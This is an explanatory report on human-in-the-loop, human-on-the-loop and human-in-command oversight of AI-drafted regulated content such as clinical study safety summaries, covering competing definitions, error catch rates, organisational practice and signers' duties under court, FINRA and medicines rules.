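# Human-in-the-Loop and Human-in-Command Oversight of AI-Assisted Work on Regulated Content

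## What do human-in-the-loop and human-in-command mean, and what is regulated content?

Human-in-the-loop and human-in-command are two ways of keeping people in charge of an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Human-in-the-loop means that a person can intervene in every decision cycle. In document work, someone usually does this by approving each text before anyone uses it. Human-in-command means that people have authority over the system's whole activity, including whether to use it at all. Both ideas matter to drug companies, hospitals, law firms and banks, which now use AI to draft or check text that can cause legal or professional trouble if it is wrong.

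A drug company that has finished a clinical trial must tell the regulator what harm the drug did. It does this in the clinical study report, a long structured document on how the trial ran and what it found. Software can pass the trial's tables of adverse events, deaths, laboratory results and vital signs to a language model, which drafts a safety summary in prose. A medical writer, a specialist in such documents, checks the draft against the tables, corrects wrong numbers, cuts repetition and moves the important findings to where a regulator will see them. A named person, such as the company's responsible medical officer, then signs the report, and the company submits it.

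*Using large language models for safety-related table summarization in clinical study reports* (Landman, Healey and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest in which Pfizer tested the drafting step in autumn 2023. Six technology companies had six weeks to build a system and then 24 hours to produce the safety sections of 22 reports. They used GPT-3.5-turbo and smaller models, which newer models have long since surpassed. Raters checked each claim against the tables, and the entries differed most in factual accuracy. An expert was still needed to rank the facts by importance. Companies have since adopted the method in routine work. Kargren and Mackinnon (2025) described how Parexel, which runs trials for drug companies, added generative AI to the system it uses to write clinical study documents and periodic safety reports. ICON, a similar firm, reports in *Why augmentation, not automation, is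 the better approach to intelligent medical writing* (2026) that writers often hear of a job only about two months before the trial data become final, and that AI assistance lets them start on the interpretation sooner. ICON sells this service, so its account is better evidence of how firms organise the work than of how accurate the results are.

### Regulated content

In this report, "regulated content" is a working term, not a legal one, for text whose accuracy, wording, approval or retention is governed by a law, a regulator or a professional duty. It covers documents under very different rules that raise the same practical problem: someone has to answer for the text even though an AI wrote or checked part of it.

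In pharmaceuticals, regulated content includes the safety summary above, the summaries of animal and laboratory studies that a company files before it first gives a drug to people, and advertising to doctors. In medicine, it includes discharge notes, replies to patients' messages and radiology reports. Trainee doctors often draft radiology reports, which senior radiologists then correct and finalise. *Large language models for error detection in radiology reports* describes this process as legally mandated. Court filings also count, because the lawyer who files a brief is responsible for its citations. In finance, regulated content includes prospectuses and brokers' advertisements to the public.

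Whether a text is regulated content depends more on its use than on its subject. If a researcher asks a chatbot to summarise a trial, reads the answer and throws it away, no one has produced regulated content. The same summary becomes regulated content once someone pastes it into a patient leaflet. A leaflet whose facts are all correct can still break a rule if it omits a mandatory warning or if nobody kept the approved version.

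### The 2019 European definitions

Much of the later usage in drug safety and AI policy goes back to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). In them, the High-Level Expert Group on AI, an advisory body to the Commission, set out seven requirements for trustworthy AI. Under the first, human agency and oversight, the group named three mechanisms. The right-hand column below applies each of them to the safety summary.

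| Arrangement | What people can do | Applied to the safety summary |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | Intervene in every decision cycle of the system | The medical writer approves or changes each draft before it enters the study report |
| Human-on-the-loop | Intervene during the design cycle and monitor the system's operation | Writers help to set the instructions and templates, follow the error figures and step in when needed |
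| Human-in-command | Oversee the system's overall activity, including its economic, societal, legal and ethical impact, and decide when and how to use it | Managers let the AI draft the laboratory section, keep the section on deaths for human writers, and can withdraw the tool |

Human-in-command authority includes deciding not to use an AI system in a particular situation, setting how much discretion people keep while they use it, and making sure that they can override it. The phrase was in use by 2017, before the guidelines appeared.

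The experts joined the three mechanisms with an "or", presenting them as alternatives rather than successive stages. They wrote that the first, human intervention in every decision cycle, is in many cases "neither possible nor desirable". That remark covers AI of every kind, and it is easy to accept for software that ranks millions of posts an hour. Documents are usually produced more slowly. A medical writer can read every draft of a study report, but a hospital that sends thousands of AI-drafted replies a day may struggle to have someone read each one properly. For most regulated content, then, whether review is possible depends on staff time, and whether it is desirable depends largely on how many errors it removes.

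An organisation can also combine the mechanisms. The expert group's follow-up checklist, *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)* (2020), repeats the definitions and asks organisations which kinds of oversight apply to their system, telling them to "choose as many as appropriate". It also asks whether the people responsible for oversight have been specifically trained in it, and whether there is a stop button or a safe procedure for aborting an operation.

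*Artificial Intelligence in Pharmacovigilance*, a December 2025 report on monitoring the safety of medicines by the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), describes all three kinds of oversight within a single project. People first decide to build an AI system (in command). They help to define its purpose and reference data, and later run quality checks on it (on the loop). If the system is only semi-automated, they also take part in each run (in the loop). The CIOMS working group adopted the European definitions but warned that the boundaries vary between sources. The report itself illustrates this, because its executive summary includes under human-on-the-loop the case in which a machine returns a result and a human checks it. The medical writer who checks a draft could therefore count as on the loop, although most people in the field would say in the loop.

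The European definition of human-in-command also leaves open whether anyone reads each output. Managers in command of a drafting tool may require a signature on every document, have staff check one document in twenty, or decide not to use the AI for the work. A fair comparison is therefore between an organisation that only approves outputs and one that also decides, based on evidence, where the AI may be used and when to stop using it.

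### Gates and switches

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish a human-in-the-loop from a human-on-the-loop by what the person's contribution causes, rather than by the picture of someone standing "in" or "on" a loop. A human-in-the-loop is constitutive, meaning that the process cannot produce an effective output without that person's contribution. A human-on-the-loop is corrective, meaning that the process produces outputs by default and the person can prevent, change or override them. They compare the first person to a gate and the second to a switch.

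The reviewer, the professional who checks an AI output before use, is a gate if the output waits for approval and a switch if it goes out unless the reviewer stops it. If the reviewer goes home early, a safety summary that needs approval stays in the queue until morning, but an AI-drafted reply that the reviewer can only stop goes to the patient after ten minutes. Baum and Laux make the same point about a well-known scale of automation from 2000. At level five the computer acts if the human approves, and at level six the human has a limited time to veto. Baum and Laux see this as a change in the kind of role the human has, whereas the scale treats it as one more step towards automation. When staff are overloaded, an approval rule first causes delays, while a veto rule first lets text go out unread.

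An approval rule stops unread text only if people read before they approve. In Baum and Laux's sense, anyone whose sign-off is mandatory is a human-in-the-loop, even if signing has become routine. They use "overseer" only for someone who is systematically prepared and positioned to monitor the process and to intervene so as to reduce the risks substantially. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) say in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* that an approval step people pass as a matter of routine provides no oversight.

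Corrective oversight can happen live, when someone watches the system and stops an output before it takes effect, or afterwards, when someone reviews logs. For example, Faas and colleagues followed eight university tutors for three months as they read anonymised conversations between students and an AI learning assistant and gave feedback on its answers. Such feedback can improve later answers but cannot withdraw one that a student has already read. Baum and Laux add an anticipatory form, in which people set limits on the system before it runs and revise them based on what it does. Human-in-command authority over documents is closest to this form, but it reaches further in one respect, because Baum and Laux consider only systems in operation, while people in command may decide never to start one.

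One person often holds both roles. A medical writer has to approve drafts before work can continue, and may also be the only person able to notice that the tool has begun to garble dosages. Baum and Laux see this as a conflict that oversight should be designed to avoid, because a person who helps run a process loses some of the detachment needed to judge it. One of their remedies is to have a second, independent person look at patterns across many outputs.

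Even gates differ in how much they involve people. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, a 2026 conference paper, distinguishes three cases using computability theory, the mathematical study of what procedures can compute. At one extreme, a human monitors the program, which finishes without any human input. In the middle case, the program does all its work, then the human answers one question, and that answer is final. In the most involved case, the program can query the human repeatedly and use each answer in what it does next. Approving a finished draft is the middle case. Some teams in the Pfizer contest came closer to the most involved case by letting people intervene while the software was still reading the tables. Landman and colleagues reported that this made data extraction much more accurate. A reviewer who sees only the finished prose has to go back to the tables to find extraction errors.

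### Errors, catches and signatures

A material error is a false statement or omission that could change a reader's decision or breach a rule. Serious errors can be much less common than errors in general. *Beyond accuracy and time saved* summarises a pilot study in which reviewers examined 356 clinical notes that an AI had drafted from recorded consultations. They found omissions in 18% of cases, invented content in 11.5%, and an error with potential for serious or imminent harm in 5.3%.

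People also disagree about where to draw the line. In *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing*, Eser, Gozin and colleagues (2025) tested AI drafts of the laboratory and animal-study summaries for two drug applications. They work for the drug company Takeda and for Weave, which sells the tool they tested. The tool ran on GPT-4-turbo, an older model. Drafting took 3.7 and 2.6 hours, compared with an estimated 100 hours by hand. They defined a critical regulatory error, which is close to a material error, as a misrepresentation or omission likely to alter how a regulator reads the evidence on safety, efficacy or compliance, and they reported none.

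Their list of lesser deficiencies is hard to reconcile with that result. The drafts gave an onset time of 11 hours where the source had 7. They assigned a "no observed adverse effect level", roughly the highest dose that does no visible harm, to test-tube studies, where the figure makes no sense. They also omitted a required analysis of the dose formulation every time. Yet the authors' two examples of a critical error were wrongly attributing a no-effect level and omitting that same analysis. To interpret a count of zero material errors, readers therefore need to know who did the counting and what rule they used.

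The catch rate is the share of erroneous AI outputs that the reviewer corrects or rejects, and the miss rate is the share that the reviewer misses. Suppose an AI drafts 200 safety summaries, 20 of them contain an error, and the reviewer corrects 14 of those 20. The catch rate is 70%, the miss rate is 30%, and 6 faulty summaries go out. Suppose also that 5 of the 20 errors were material, meaning that they could mislead a regulator, and that the reviewer caught 3 of those. The catch rate for material errors is then 60%, and 2 of the summaries that go out contain a material error.

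The same figures can look much better when reported as accuracy. If the reviewer adds no new mistakes, 194 of the 200 signed summaries, or 97%, are free of error. But 180 of them, or 90%, were free of error before review, so a reviewer who signed everything unread would have 90% accuracy and a catch rate of zero. The number of corrections isn't enough to calculate the catch rate either, because it leaves out the errors reviewers missed. To measure the catch rate, someone has to recheck the signed documents independently, or plant known errors and count how many the reviewers catch.

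*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports a very small real case. An audit of 50 AI-drafted discharge notes found one that recorded a splint and a dressing nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians (83%) who worked from that draft removed the entry, and the least experienced left it in. The audit also found six omissions, but physicians writing by hand had left out the same items in 21 of 36 notes, which suggests that few of the omissions were material.

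Sign-off is the recorded act by which a named person approves content and accepts responsibility for it. The record does not show how carefully that person read the content, and firms have reasons to reduce that reading. *Accelerating the content lifecycle*, a pharmaphorum article sponsored by the software vendor Veeva, describes AI agents doing the preliminary checks on drug advertising while the human reviewer keeps final accountability. In the same article, a marketing operations director at Moderna, an early customer, hopes for "an almost touch-free review process". A firm could do both, and the signer would then be responsible for text that hardly anyone had examined.

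Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. The evidence for it is stronger when a reviewer would have got a figure right from the tables alone but accepts a wrong one after reading the AI's version first. A missed error alone does not prove automation bias, since people overlook mistakes in human drafts too. Good past performance can make the bias worse, and CIOMS lists it as a particular risk with systems that did well in validation. One countermeasure is cognitive forcing, a procedure that requires a person to form a judgment before seeing the AI's answer. For the safety summary, the medical writer would read the adverse-event tables and note the main findings before opening the AI's draft.

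## Has human-in-command replaced human-in-the-loop?

Events since 2017 do not suggest that human-in-command has replaced human-in-the-loop. European policymakers, unions and employers have adopted the phrase "human-in-command", but they mean different things by it, and most of the organisations that researchers have studied still rely on a person to check the output.

### The 2017 opinion and what followed

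An early use of "human-in-command" comes from the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), a body through which employers, trade unions and other civil society groups advise the EU's institutions. The EESC's *Sztuczna inteligencja* (2017), the Polish text of its opinion on AI in the EU's Official Journal, calls for a human-in-command approach, under which machines remain machines and people can keep control of them at all times. The committee adopted the opinion on 31 May 2017 by 159 votes to 3, with 14 abstentions.

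The better-known wording came from Catelijne Muller, the committee member who drafted the opinion. In the EESC press release *Artificial Intelligence*, Muller argued that command means more than technical control and extends to "if, when and how" people use AI in everyday life. Those words are not in the opinion, where the nearest passage is a call to settle which decisions people may and may not hand to AI, and when a human should step in. Muller's "if" more plainly allows for the answer that a hospital or a company should not use AI for a task at all.

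The opinion also uses the phrase in a narrower sense. In its passages on work and education, human-in-command means that employees who work with AI keep enough autonomy and control over their own jobs, and the committee wanted them to help develop the systems they would use. A drug company may be fully in command of its drafting tool in the broader sense but not in this one, if the medical writer who has to use the tool has no say over it.

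In March 2018 the European Commission announced that it would set up an expert group on AI. According to EU Reporter, Muller said that the announcement fully took up the requests in the 2017 opinion, including one for a European ethical code. The expert group later wrote the 2019 guidelines. Their definition of human-in-command closely resembles Muller's phrase, though this does not prove that the group borrowed it. The EESC repeated its own demand in a January 2019 position paper.

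Muller did not always use the phrase "in command" in the same way. Agence Europe's *EESC says EU has something to say on artificial intelligence* reports that Muller proposed dividing decisions by risk. People would make the high-risk decisions, perhaps with a machine's help. A machine could make others, but only if a human could explain its reasons, and Muller used "in command" to describe the human's role in this second case. Someone could meet that condition without being able to switch the machine off.

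Unions and employers have since both used the phrase in arguments about AI at work. According to industriAll Europe, a federation of industrial unions, the European Trade Union Confederation wants an EU directive that guarantees "human in command", including a right for workers to challenge and overturn automated decisions. Employers use the phrase to argue against new law. When the EESC adopted an opinion on "pro-worker AI", its Employers' Group proposed a counter-opinion, which received 112 votes in favour and 136 against. BIA's *EESC Employers' Group lodges counter-opinion*, a notice from a Bulgarian business association, quotes the group's president, Stefano Mallia, as saying that the EU should enforce its existing laws to ensure that firms follow the human-in-command principle. Both sides can endorse the phrase because it does not specify who is in command or what they may do.

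The term "human-in-command" has not displaced other wording either. Members of the European Parliament's employment committee asked for human oversight of all decisions that algorithmic management systems take or support (European Parliament, *MEPs call for new rules on the use of algorithmic management*). Because that demand applies to each decision, it draws at least as much on the older human-in-the-loop model as on human-in-command. The full Parliament then adopted a resolution on the subject by 451 votes to 45, with 153 abstentions (European Parliament, *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace*, 2025). When the EESC returned to AI and working conditions in March 2026, its own summary used the term "human control" (EESC, 2026). All of these texts concern how employers manage people. "Human-in-command" is rarer in guidance on regulated content,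 although the CIOMS report on drug safety uses it alongside the two loop terms.

### Conflicting definitions

Definitions diverge further outside EU policy. *Human agency and oversight* (Kopeinik, Scher et al., 2023), a white paper from the testing company SGS and the Austrian research centre Know-Center, ranks four arrangements by how much work they leave to people. Human-in-command ranks highest, with "active involvement of a human actor in all decisions" and a very high workload, as when a person uses a calculator, a translation app or a spelling checker. Human-in-the-loop ranks second because the person takes part only in an essential share of the decisions. But the paper also describes human-in-command as supervising the system's operation and its deployment status, which is much closer to the 2019 meaning. Kopeinik and colleagues acknowledge that people in the field define these terms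 vaguely and use them inconsistently.

Workday, which sells personnel and finance software, sorts decisions differently in a guide for business customers. Human-in-the-loop means that AI proposes and a person reviews and approves. Human-in-command means that a person makes the final decision and AI is only an input. Workday reserves human-in-command for decisions with serious legal, financial, ethical or personal consequences. The distinction makes sense for hiring, where a manager can weigh an AI score among many other factors. It is harder to apply to a document that AI has written, because a medical writer who approves the draft makes the final decision even though the AI chose the words and probably the order of the findings.

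A definition of human-in-command can clash with its own example. In *AI and Human Oversight*, Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) place human-in-command at the governance level, where people keep ultimate authority over a system's objectives. But the researcher's role in their clinical example is much like the one in their example of human-in-the-loop. In the human-in-command example, an AI predicts safety risks in a drug trial and a researcher approves, modifies or rejects its recommendations. In the human-in-the-loop example, an AI selects trial participants and a researcher reviews the selections.

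| Source | Meaning of human-in-command | Applied to an AI-drafted safety summary |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 European guidelines | Authority over the system's whole use | Managers decide which sections the AI may draft, and can withdraw it |
| Kopeinik and colleagues | Active human involvement in all decisions | The writer starts every operation and decides on every passage |
| Workday | A human makes the final call, with AI as an input | The writer decides what the summary will say and consults the AI's version |
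| Kandikatla and Radeljić | Ultimate authority, illustrated by approval of each recommendation | The medical officer accepts, changes or rejects each of the AI's findings |

This report uses human-in-command in its 2019 sense, with Muller's "if" included, to mean authority over whether, when and how an organisation uses the AI, and the power to override or stop it. This choice affects the answer to the section's question. Under the SGS scale's definition, a company that moved to human-in-command would give its writers more work on every document. Under the 2019 definition, the same move might give them less, because managers could decide that some documents need only spot checks. A company procedure that requires "human-in-command oversight" without defining the term could therefore lead two departments to do opposite things.

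*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes something like the 2019 idea under a different name: a human "over the loop", who sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. It recommends using all three positions, with a human over the loop to approve a system, on the loop to monitor it, and in the loop for cases above a certain value or involving vulnerable people. The person over the loop can supervise many cases but learns late of harm to any one individual, which is a reason to keep someone closer to the work.

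### What organisations do

Some of the most detailed recent evidence on practice comes from software engineering, where people check AI-written code much as a medical writer checks AI-written prose. Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, interviewed 18 senior practitioners in March and April 2026. The interviewees worked in fields including telecoms, defence, car-making, banking, insurance and government. Bosch and colleagues then built a five-level scale of human oversight:

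- None: people accept AI outputs without systematic review.
- Reactive: people intervene after someone has detected a problem.
- Human-in-the-loop: people review outputs at defined points before action.
- Human-on-the-loop: people monitor and intervene only exceptionally.
- Strategic: people set the intent, the limits and the rules for exceptions, and the AI works within them with little supervision.

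They call human-in-the-loop "the universal current default". Interviewees widely expected a move to human-on-the-loop, but this was still rare, and nobody said the strategic level was already in use. At that top level, people decide the limits in advance, as they do in human-in-command. Unlike the strategic level, though, human-in-command in the 2019 sense lets people keep the AI under close supervision for as long as they like.

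"Universal" slightly overstates the findings. At one national digital-infrastructure body, AI agents help to write requirements, code and tests and to analyse legal documents, while people mostly oversee the work. About 94% of its development staff use generative AI every day, and the body was still developing its internal policies. Bosch and colleagues chose interviewees for variety, partly through their own professional networks, so the study cannot show how common each way of working is across all organisations. Still, if human-in-command had replaced human-in-the-loop, interviews with 18 senior people from such different fields would probably have shown some sign of it.

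The interviews also show how the two models fit together. A retail bank in the study requires a human in the loop for all its AI systems. The individual checks are human-in-the-loop, but the policy requiring them is human-in-command, because the bank decided how its staff may use AI and accepted slower work in exchange for lower risk. A consultant on underwater vehicles for the energy industry wanted humans in the loop at first and would then "incrementally release the human" as confidence in a system grew. The consultant had seen engineers skip the decision about when to release the human, extending a vehicle's autonomy without repeating the controlled tests. The vehicle, worth $5 million, strayed off course during a trial and set off its own emergency stop.

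The published evidence on regulated documents themselves is thinner and more commercial. Pallavi (2026), in *Orchestrating an AI-first regulatory organization*, describes three arrangements for human oversight. The article appears on the website of the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society, a professional body for people who handle approvals of drugs and medical devices. Pallavi works for the software company Veeva, which sponsored the article, and the society states that the views are the sponsor's. Under human-in-the-loop, a person reviews, edits and approves every step. Pallavi calls this the "current, proven standard" and recommends it for complex work that could affect patients. Under human-on-the-loop, which some leading drug companies are piloting, AI completes routine tasks within set limits while a central team monitors it. Under "human by exception", which is only now emerging,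 AI does a whole task and alerts an expert when the quality is lower than expected. Pallavi proposes this for low-risk, high-volume work.

Pallavi has no category called human-in-command and expects more tasks to move from the first arrangement towards the third. The exception rule has a weakness for text, because when an AI gets a figure wrong, as the tool in the Takeda study did, the expert is brought in only if something detects the mistake. Pallavi does propose a new job, the agent manager, who would test what each AI agent can and cannot do, deal with changes in its performance, and justify its decisions to inspectors. These duties cover much of human-in-command work, but Pallavi does not say whether the agent manager could also take an agent out of service.

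Organisations that report a human in the loop may not be doing the same thing. In *Beyond the Principle*, Ozturk and Hartzel (2026) studied generative AI in eight organisations, some regulated and some not. They describe human-in-the-loop as the near-universal response to the technology's risks, but found that the term covered three set-ups. In the first, the end user verifies the AI's recommendation. In the second, people do the core work and the AI contributes at structured checkpoints. In the third, the AI carries out a series of steps while people supervise at gates and handle exceptions. A lawyer who writes a brief and asks an AI to check the citations would then be "in the loop", and so would a lawyer who approves a brief that the AI researched, wrote and formatted.

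### Whether to keep the word "loop"

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, think the loop metaphor itself is at fault. They trace it to engineering, where a loop is a real circuit. In a remotely operated machine, sensors send information to a controller, which sends instructions back to the moving parts. An engineer can put a person into that circuit to control the machine. In most decision systems, information comes in from many places and a decision goes out, but the decision does not routinely go back to where the information came from.

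A second confusion comes from everyday speech, where keeping a colleague "in the loop" means keeping them informed, usually without expecting them to act. Wilson and colleagues distinguish this information loop from a control loop, in which someone's decision changes what happens. A company that says it has a human in the loop can let customers assume that person has control when they only receive information. Wilson and colleagues call this humanwashing, by analogy with greenwashing. For example, a lawyer who gets a copy of every AI-drafted client letter after it has been sent is in the loop in the everyday sense but can't stop any of the letters.

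Engineering is only one origin of the phrase "human-in-the-loop". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) identifies three traditions that have merged in it. In aviation, the human is there to prevent unintended harm. In the debate on autonomous weapons, the human authorises consequential actions. In machine learning, the human's responses help to train the model further. A medical writer who corrects a draft may be doing all three, and the corrections could improve the tool even if the writer missed a serious error.

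Wilson and colleagues accept that systems that learn from people's feedback contain a loop, but they point out that this loop teaches the machine and does not provide oversight. For systems in use, they want people to ask what effect the human is supposed to have and whether anyone has evidence of it. A fuller description would say who is involved, what they can see, when they can intervene and whether their intervention changes anything. Their argument is about language, and although they propose to survey how often people in these roles override the AI, they have not yet done so. The loop metaphor also fits some document work better than they allow, such as when a writer returns a draft with comments and the AI revises it. It fits the final signature badly, and that signature is usually what companies mean when they promise a human in the loop.

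Baum and Laux agree with much of this complaint but would keep the terms. They object that "human-in-the-loop" now covers both an annotator who labels training examples for a learning system and a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation. Their causal distinction between gates and switches can be applied by asking whether the text would still go out if the person did nothing. An auditor could answer that from the approval settings in a document system, without judging how attentive the reviewer was. A company also needs short names for its procedures, and a rule such as the bank's would be hard to write or enforce without them. *Beyond Procedural Compliance* (2025) similarly treats the in-the-loop, on-the-loop and in-command models as useful in regulated institutions but only a partial account of oversight.

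Baum and Laux acknowledge that the causal definition leaves much undescribed. Two reviewers can have the same power to block a document while one forms a judgment independently and the other relies on the AI's account of the facts. They treat this difference as a separate matter, to be described alongside the person's causal role. They also hold that the right role is typically necessary for effective oversight but not sufficient, because the person needs information, ability and authority too. So their disagreement with Wilson and colleagues is fairly narrow. "Human-in-the-loop" is worth keeping as the name of a position in a workflow, provided nobody uses it as evidence that the person in that position catches errors.

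### Vocabulary, policy and practice

Policy has moved further than practice. British finance is a good example, though the people involved seldom use the term human-in-command. In late 2025 the Bank of England held three roundtables with banks and insurers. The Bank's *Summary of AI roundtables Feb 2026* (2026) records a view that agentic AI, which carries out several steps on its own, had challenged the idea of a human in the loop. Several participants wanted risk managers to put more weight on testing, monitoring and limits on what whole systems may do. The Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) describe a February meeting where industry experts debated whether a human in the loop was sufficient and how to define the term consistently across sectors. One member expected errors to become so numerous and varied that people might struggle to detect them from the outputs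 alone.

Some regulators go further and warn that human oversight of individual outputs is an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI, according to *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, an article on the trade site Risk.net. They want financial institutions to allocate responsibility for the integrity of the entire process, as institutions would have done before the technology arrived. This approach is close in substance to the 2019 definition, but it has not replaced the older safeguard. When the Bank's expert group met again in June 2026, one of its workshops still listed a human in the loop among the features that make AI systems explainable and transparent, according to the June *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026).

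The term human-in-command has spread mainly through European institutions and labour politics, and it has no settled meaning. In policy, regulators and industry bodies increasingly want someone to answer for the whole system, usually in addition to checks on its outputs. In practice, human-in-the-loop remains the norm, and the movement people report is towards human-on-the-loop, not the human-in-command approach the EESC asked for. A company can move its staff on to the loop by no longer requiring them to approve each draft, whereas human-in-command also requires someone with the authority and information to restrict or withdraw the tool.

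## What do laws and professional rules require of the person who signs?

Most rules that require someone to sign an AI-assisted document are older than generative AI. US lawyers must sign what they file in federal court, and a qualified manager must approve most of a brokerage firm's advertising before the public sees it. Both duties apply whether a person or a machine wrote the text. The newer European rules focus on how people check text and how organisations run their AI systems, and seldom mention signatures. A signer's duty may be strict, vague or absent, depending on where the document is going.

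### Court filings and legal work

Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires at least one of a party's lawyers to personally sign each paper the party files in a federal civil case. The court must strike an unsigned paper unless someone promptly corrects the omission. By filing the paper, the lawyer certifies that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious case for changing it, and that its factual claims have evidence behind them or probably will after further investigation. The lawyer certifies this to the best of their knowledge and belief, "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances".

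Because Rule 11 requires a reasonable inquiry, an honest mistake is not always a defence. A lawyer who sincerely trusts a citation from an AI tool but never looks it up has not made a reasonable inquiry, and courts have sanctioned lawyers for this. The rule doesn't require lawyers to record their inquiry or disclose that they used AI, although some judges have ordered disclosure in their own courts.

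In *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989), the Supreme Court described the signer's responsibility under Rule 11 as personal and nondelegable, and held that a court could sanction only the individual who signed. A 1993 amendment changed who can be sanctioned, so the law firm now normally shares responsibility for a violation. That gives firms a financial reason to control their AI tools, but Rule 11 leaves the choice of tools to them.

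Lawyers have more professional guidance on AI tools. The American Bar Association (ABA) publishes the Model Rules of Professional Conduct, and lawyers are bound by the version their state adopts. The ABA's Formal Opinion 512 (July 2024), which is advisory, explains how the Model Rules apply to generative AI. Under the duty of competence in Rule 1.1, lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what their tool can and can't do. They must also verify its output independently, to a degree that depends on the tool and the task.

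In the opinion's example, a lawyer uses AI to summarise a large set of long contracts. If the lawyer has already tested the tool on a smaller group and found the summaries accurate when compared with the contracts, the lawyer does not necessarily have to read the whole set. This is closer to human-on-the-loop than to human-in-the-loop. Relying on that test is sensible only while the remaining contracts resemble the tested ones and the vendor has not changed the model.

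For court papers, however, the opinion requires lawyers to review the AI's output, including its citations, before filing. They must correct misstatements and misleading arguments, and add any missing authorities that control the case. These requirements follow partly from Model Rule 3.3, the duty of candour towards the court.

Opinion 512 also applies to lawyers who do not sign the work. Under Model Rules 5.1 and 5.3, managing lawyers must set clear policies on how the firm may use generative AI, and supervising lawyers must make reasonable efforts to ensure that staff follow them. A lawyer must also get a client's informed consent before entering information about the client's case into a tool that learns from its inputs, and standard wording in the engagement letter is not enough. The opinion does not require a log of each review, so a firm that has to prove its compliance will rely mainly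 on its own policy, training records and client consents.

### Brokers' communications

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body, supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission, that oversees US brokerage firms. Its Rule 2210 sorts written communications by audience. A retail communication goes to more than 25 retail investors within any 30-day period. Correspondence goes to 25 or fewer, and institutional communications go only to institutional investors such as banks and insurers.

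A registered principal, meaning a manager with the appropriate FINRA qualification, must approve each retail communication before the firm uses it or files it with FINRA, whichever comes first. Exceptions include posts in interactive online forums, which the firm may supervise as it does correspondence. A principal normally has to approve an AI-drafted market comment before the firm sends it to 30 retail clients, but Rule 2210 does not require prior approval if the firm sends it to only 20 within a 30-day period.

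Rule 2210 requires the firm to keep a copy of the communication, the dates of first and last use, the name of the principal who approved it and the date of approval. The firm must also record the source of any statistical table or chart, which is useful when an AI has supplied the figures. The rule does not prescribe how the principal should read the text, but it requires the text to be fair and balanced and bans false, exaggerated or misleading statements. A firm with a complete approval record can therefore still break the rule if the text fails these standards.

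FINRA's rules on correspondence are more explicit about reading. Under Rule 3110, its general rule on supervision, firms choose what to review based on risk, and their records must identify the reviewer, the message, the date and any action taken on a significant problem. A note to the rule states, "Merely opening a communication is not sufficient review." The note does not apply to principals who approve advertisements, although it would be odd for FINRA to accept less from them.

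In Regulatory Notice 24-09 (June 2024), FINRA reminded firms that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. A firm that uses AI in its supervisory system should have procedures covering the model's accuracy and reliability, among other things. The notice creates no new duties. A firm may still use AI for any kind of communication if it can supervise the result.

### Medicines

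ICH E3, a 1995 international guideline on clinical study reports, provides for the signature of the lead investigator or the company's responsible medical officer. In its sample form, the signer confirms that they have read the report and that, to the best of their knowledge, it accurately describes the conduct and results of the study. If a company signs electronically under US rules, the record must also show the signer's name, the date and time, and what the signature means, such as review or approval.

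Recent guidance on AI in medicines is mostly about the AI system. The December 2025 CIOMS report on drug safety monitoring is an expert consensus that does not bind companies or regulators. Durand (2025), in the European Medicines Agency (EMA) presentation *CIOMS Working Group XIV*, called it a broad framework of best practices rather than a detailed technical guide. The public consultation drew more than 1,000 comments from 46 organisations.

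The report links oversight to risk. Its chapters on risk, oversight and governance give a default and some reasons to depart from it, but do not match human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command to fixed risk levels. Some human oversight is always necessary. A company that wants to run a drug-safety process with nobody in or on the loop should justify this with a risk assessment and add other safeguards. A person should fully control the final output where the AI performs worse than people, the case is ambiguous or the risk is unacceptably high.

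CIOMS points to a method that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has proposed for rating the risk. The company first defines the question that the AI will help to answer and how it will use the AI's output. It then rates how much the AI influences the decision compared with other evidence, and how much harm a wrong decision would do. Risk rises with either rating. For the safety summary, the harm rating would be high because a missed death or liver injury could mislead the regulator. The influence rating would depend on whether the medical writer also works through the tables.

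The level of oversight can then change over time. A company might start with people reviewing a high proportion of outputs and gradually check fewer as the results prove reliable. Oversight may also need to increase. In the report's example, if an AI that sorts reports of side effects misses some serious ones, people may have to review every report it labelled non-serious until the company understands the fault. If repair would be too costly or ineffective, the company should retire the system.

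CIOMS lets risk determine the amount of human oversight, but it also lets a company count existing oversight when it assesses that risk. A company could therefore rate a drafting tool as low risk because a medical writer checks every draft, without knowing what share of errors the writer catches. CIOMS warns that human review does not by itself guarantee accurate output, and calls for monitoring against targets set in advance. Those targets would need to include the writer's catch rate, because the low risk rating depends on it.

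CIOMS recommends a sign-off on the AI system itself. Before a company puts the system into use, a governance body with members from different departments should name someone accountable for each stage of the system's life and have the documentation signed off. The body should be ready to intervene in the system or disable it, and changes to the system should go through the same process. For the EU, the CIOMS report suggests that companies declare AI components in the pharmacovigilance system master file, which describes their safety monitoring. It expects inspectors to look more closely at such records.

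The EMA and the FDA took a similar approach in ten joint principles, which the EMA published as *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026). Under these principles, companies should define an AI system's role and scope, match validation and oversight to the risk, document their data and analytical decisions traceably, and re-evaluate the system periodically. They should also assess how the complete system performs, "including human-AI interactions". For a drafting tool, a company following this principle would test the medical writer and the AI together, which is more informative than testing the AI alone.

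None of the ten principles requires a signature or human review of each output. They are intended as a foundation for good practice and have no start date or penalties. They cover AI that generates or analyses evidence about a drug. A tool that extracts adverse events from trial tables seems to fit that description, but it's less clear whether a tool that only rewrites a finished paragraph does.

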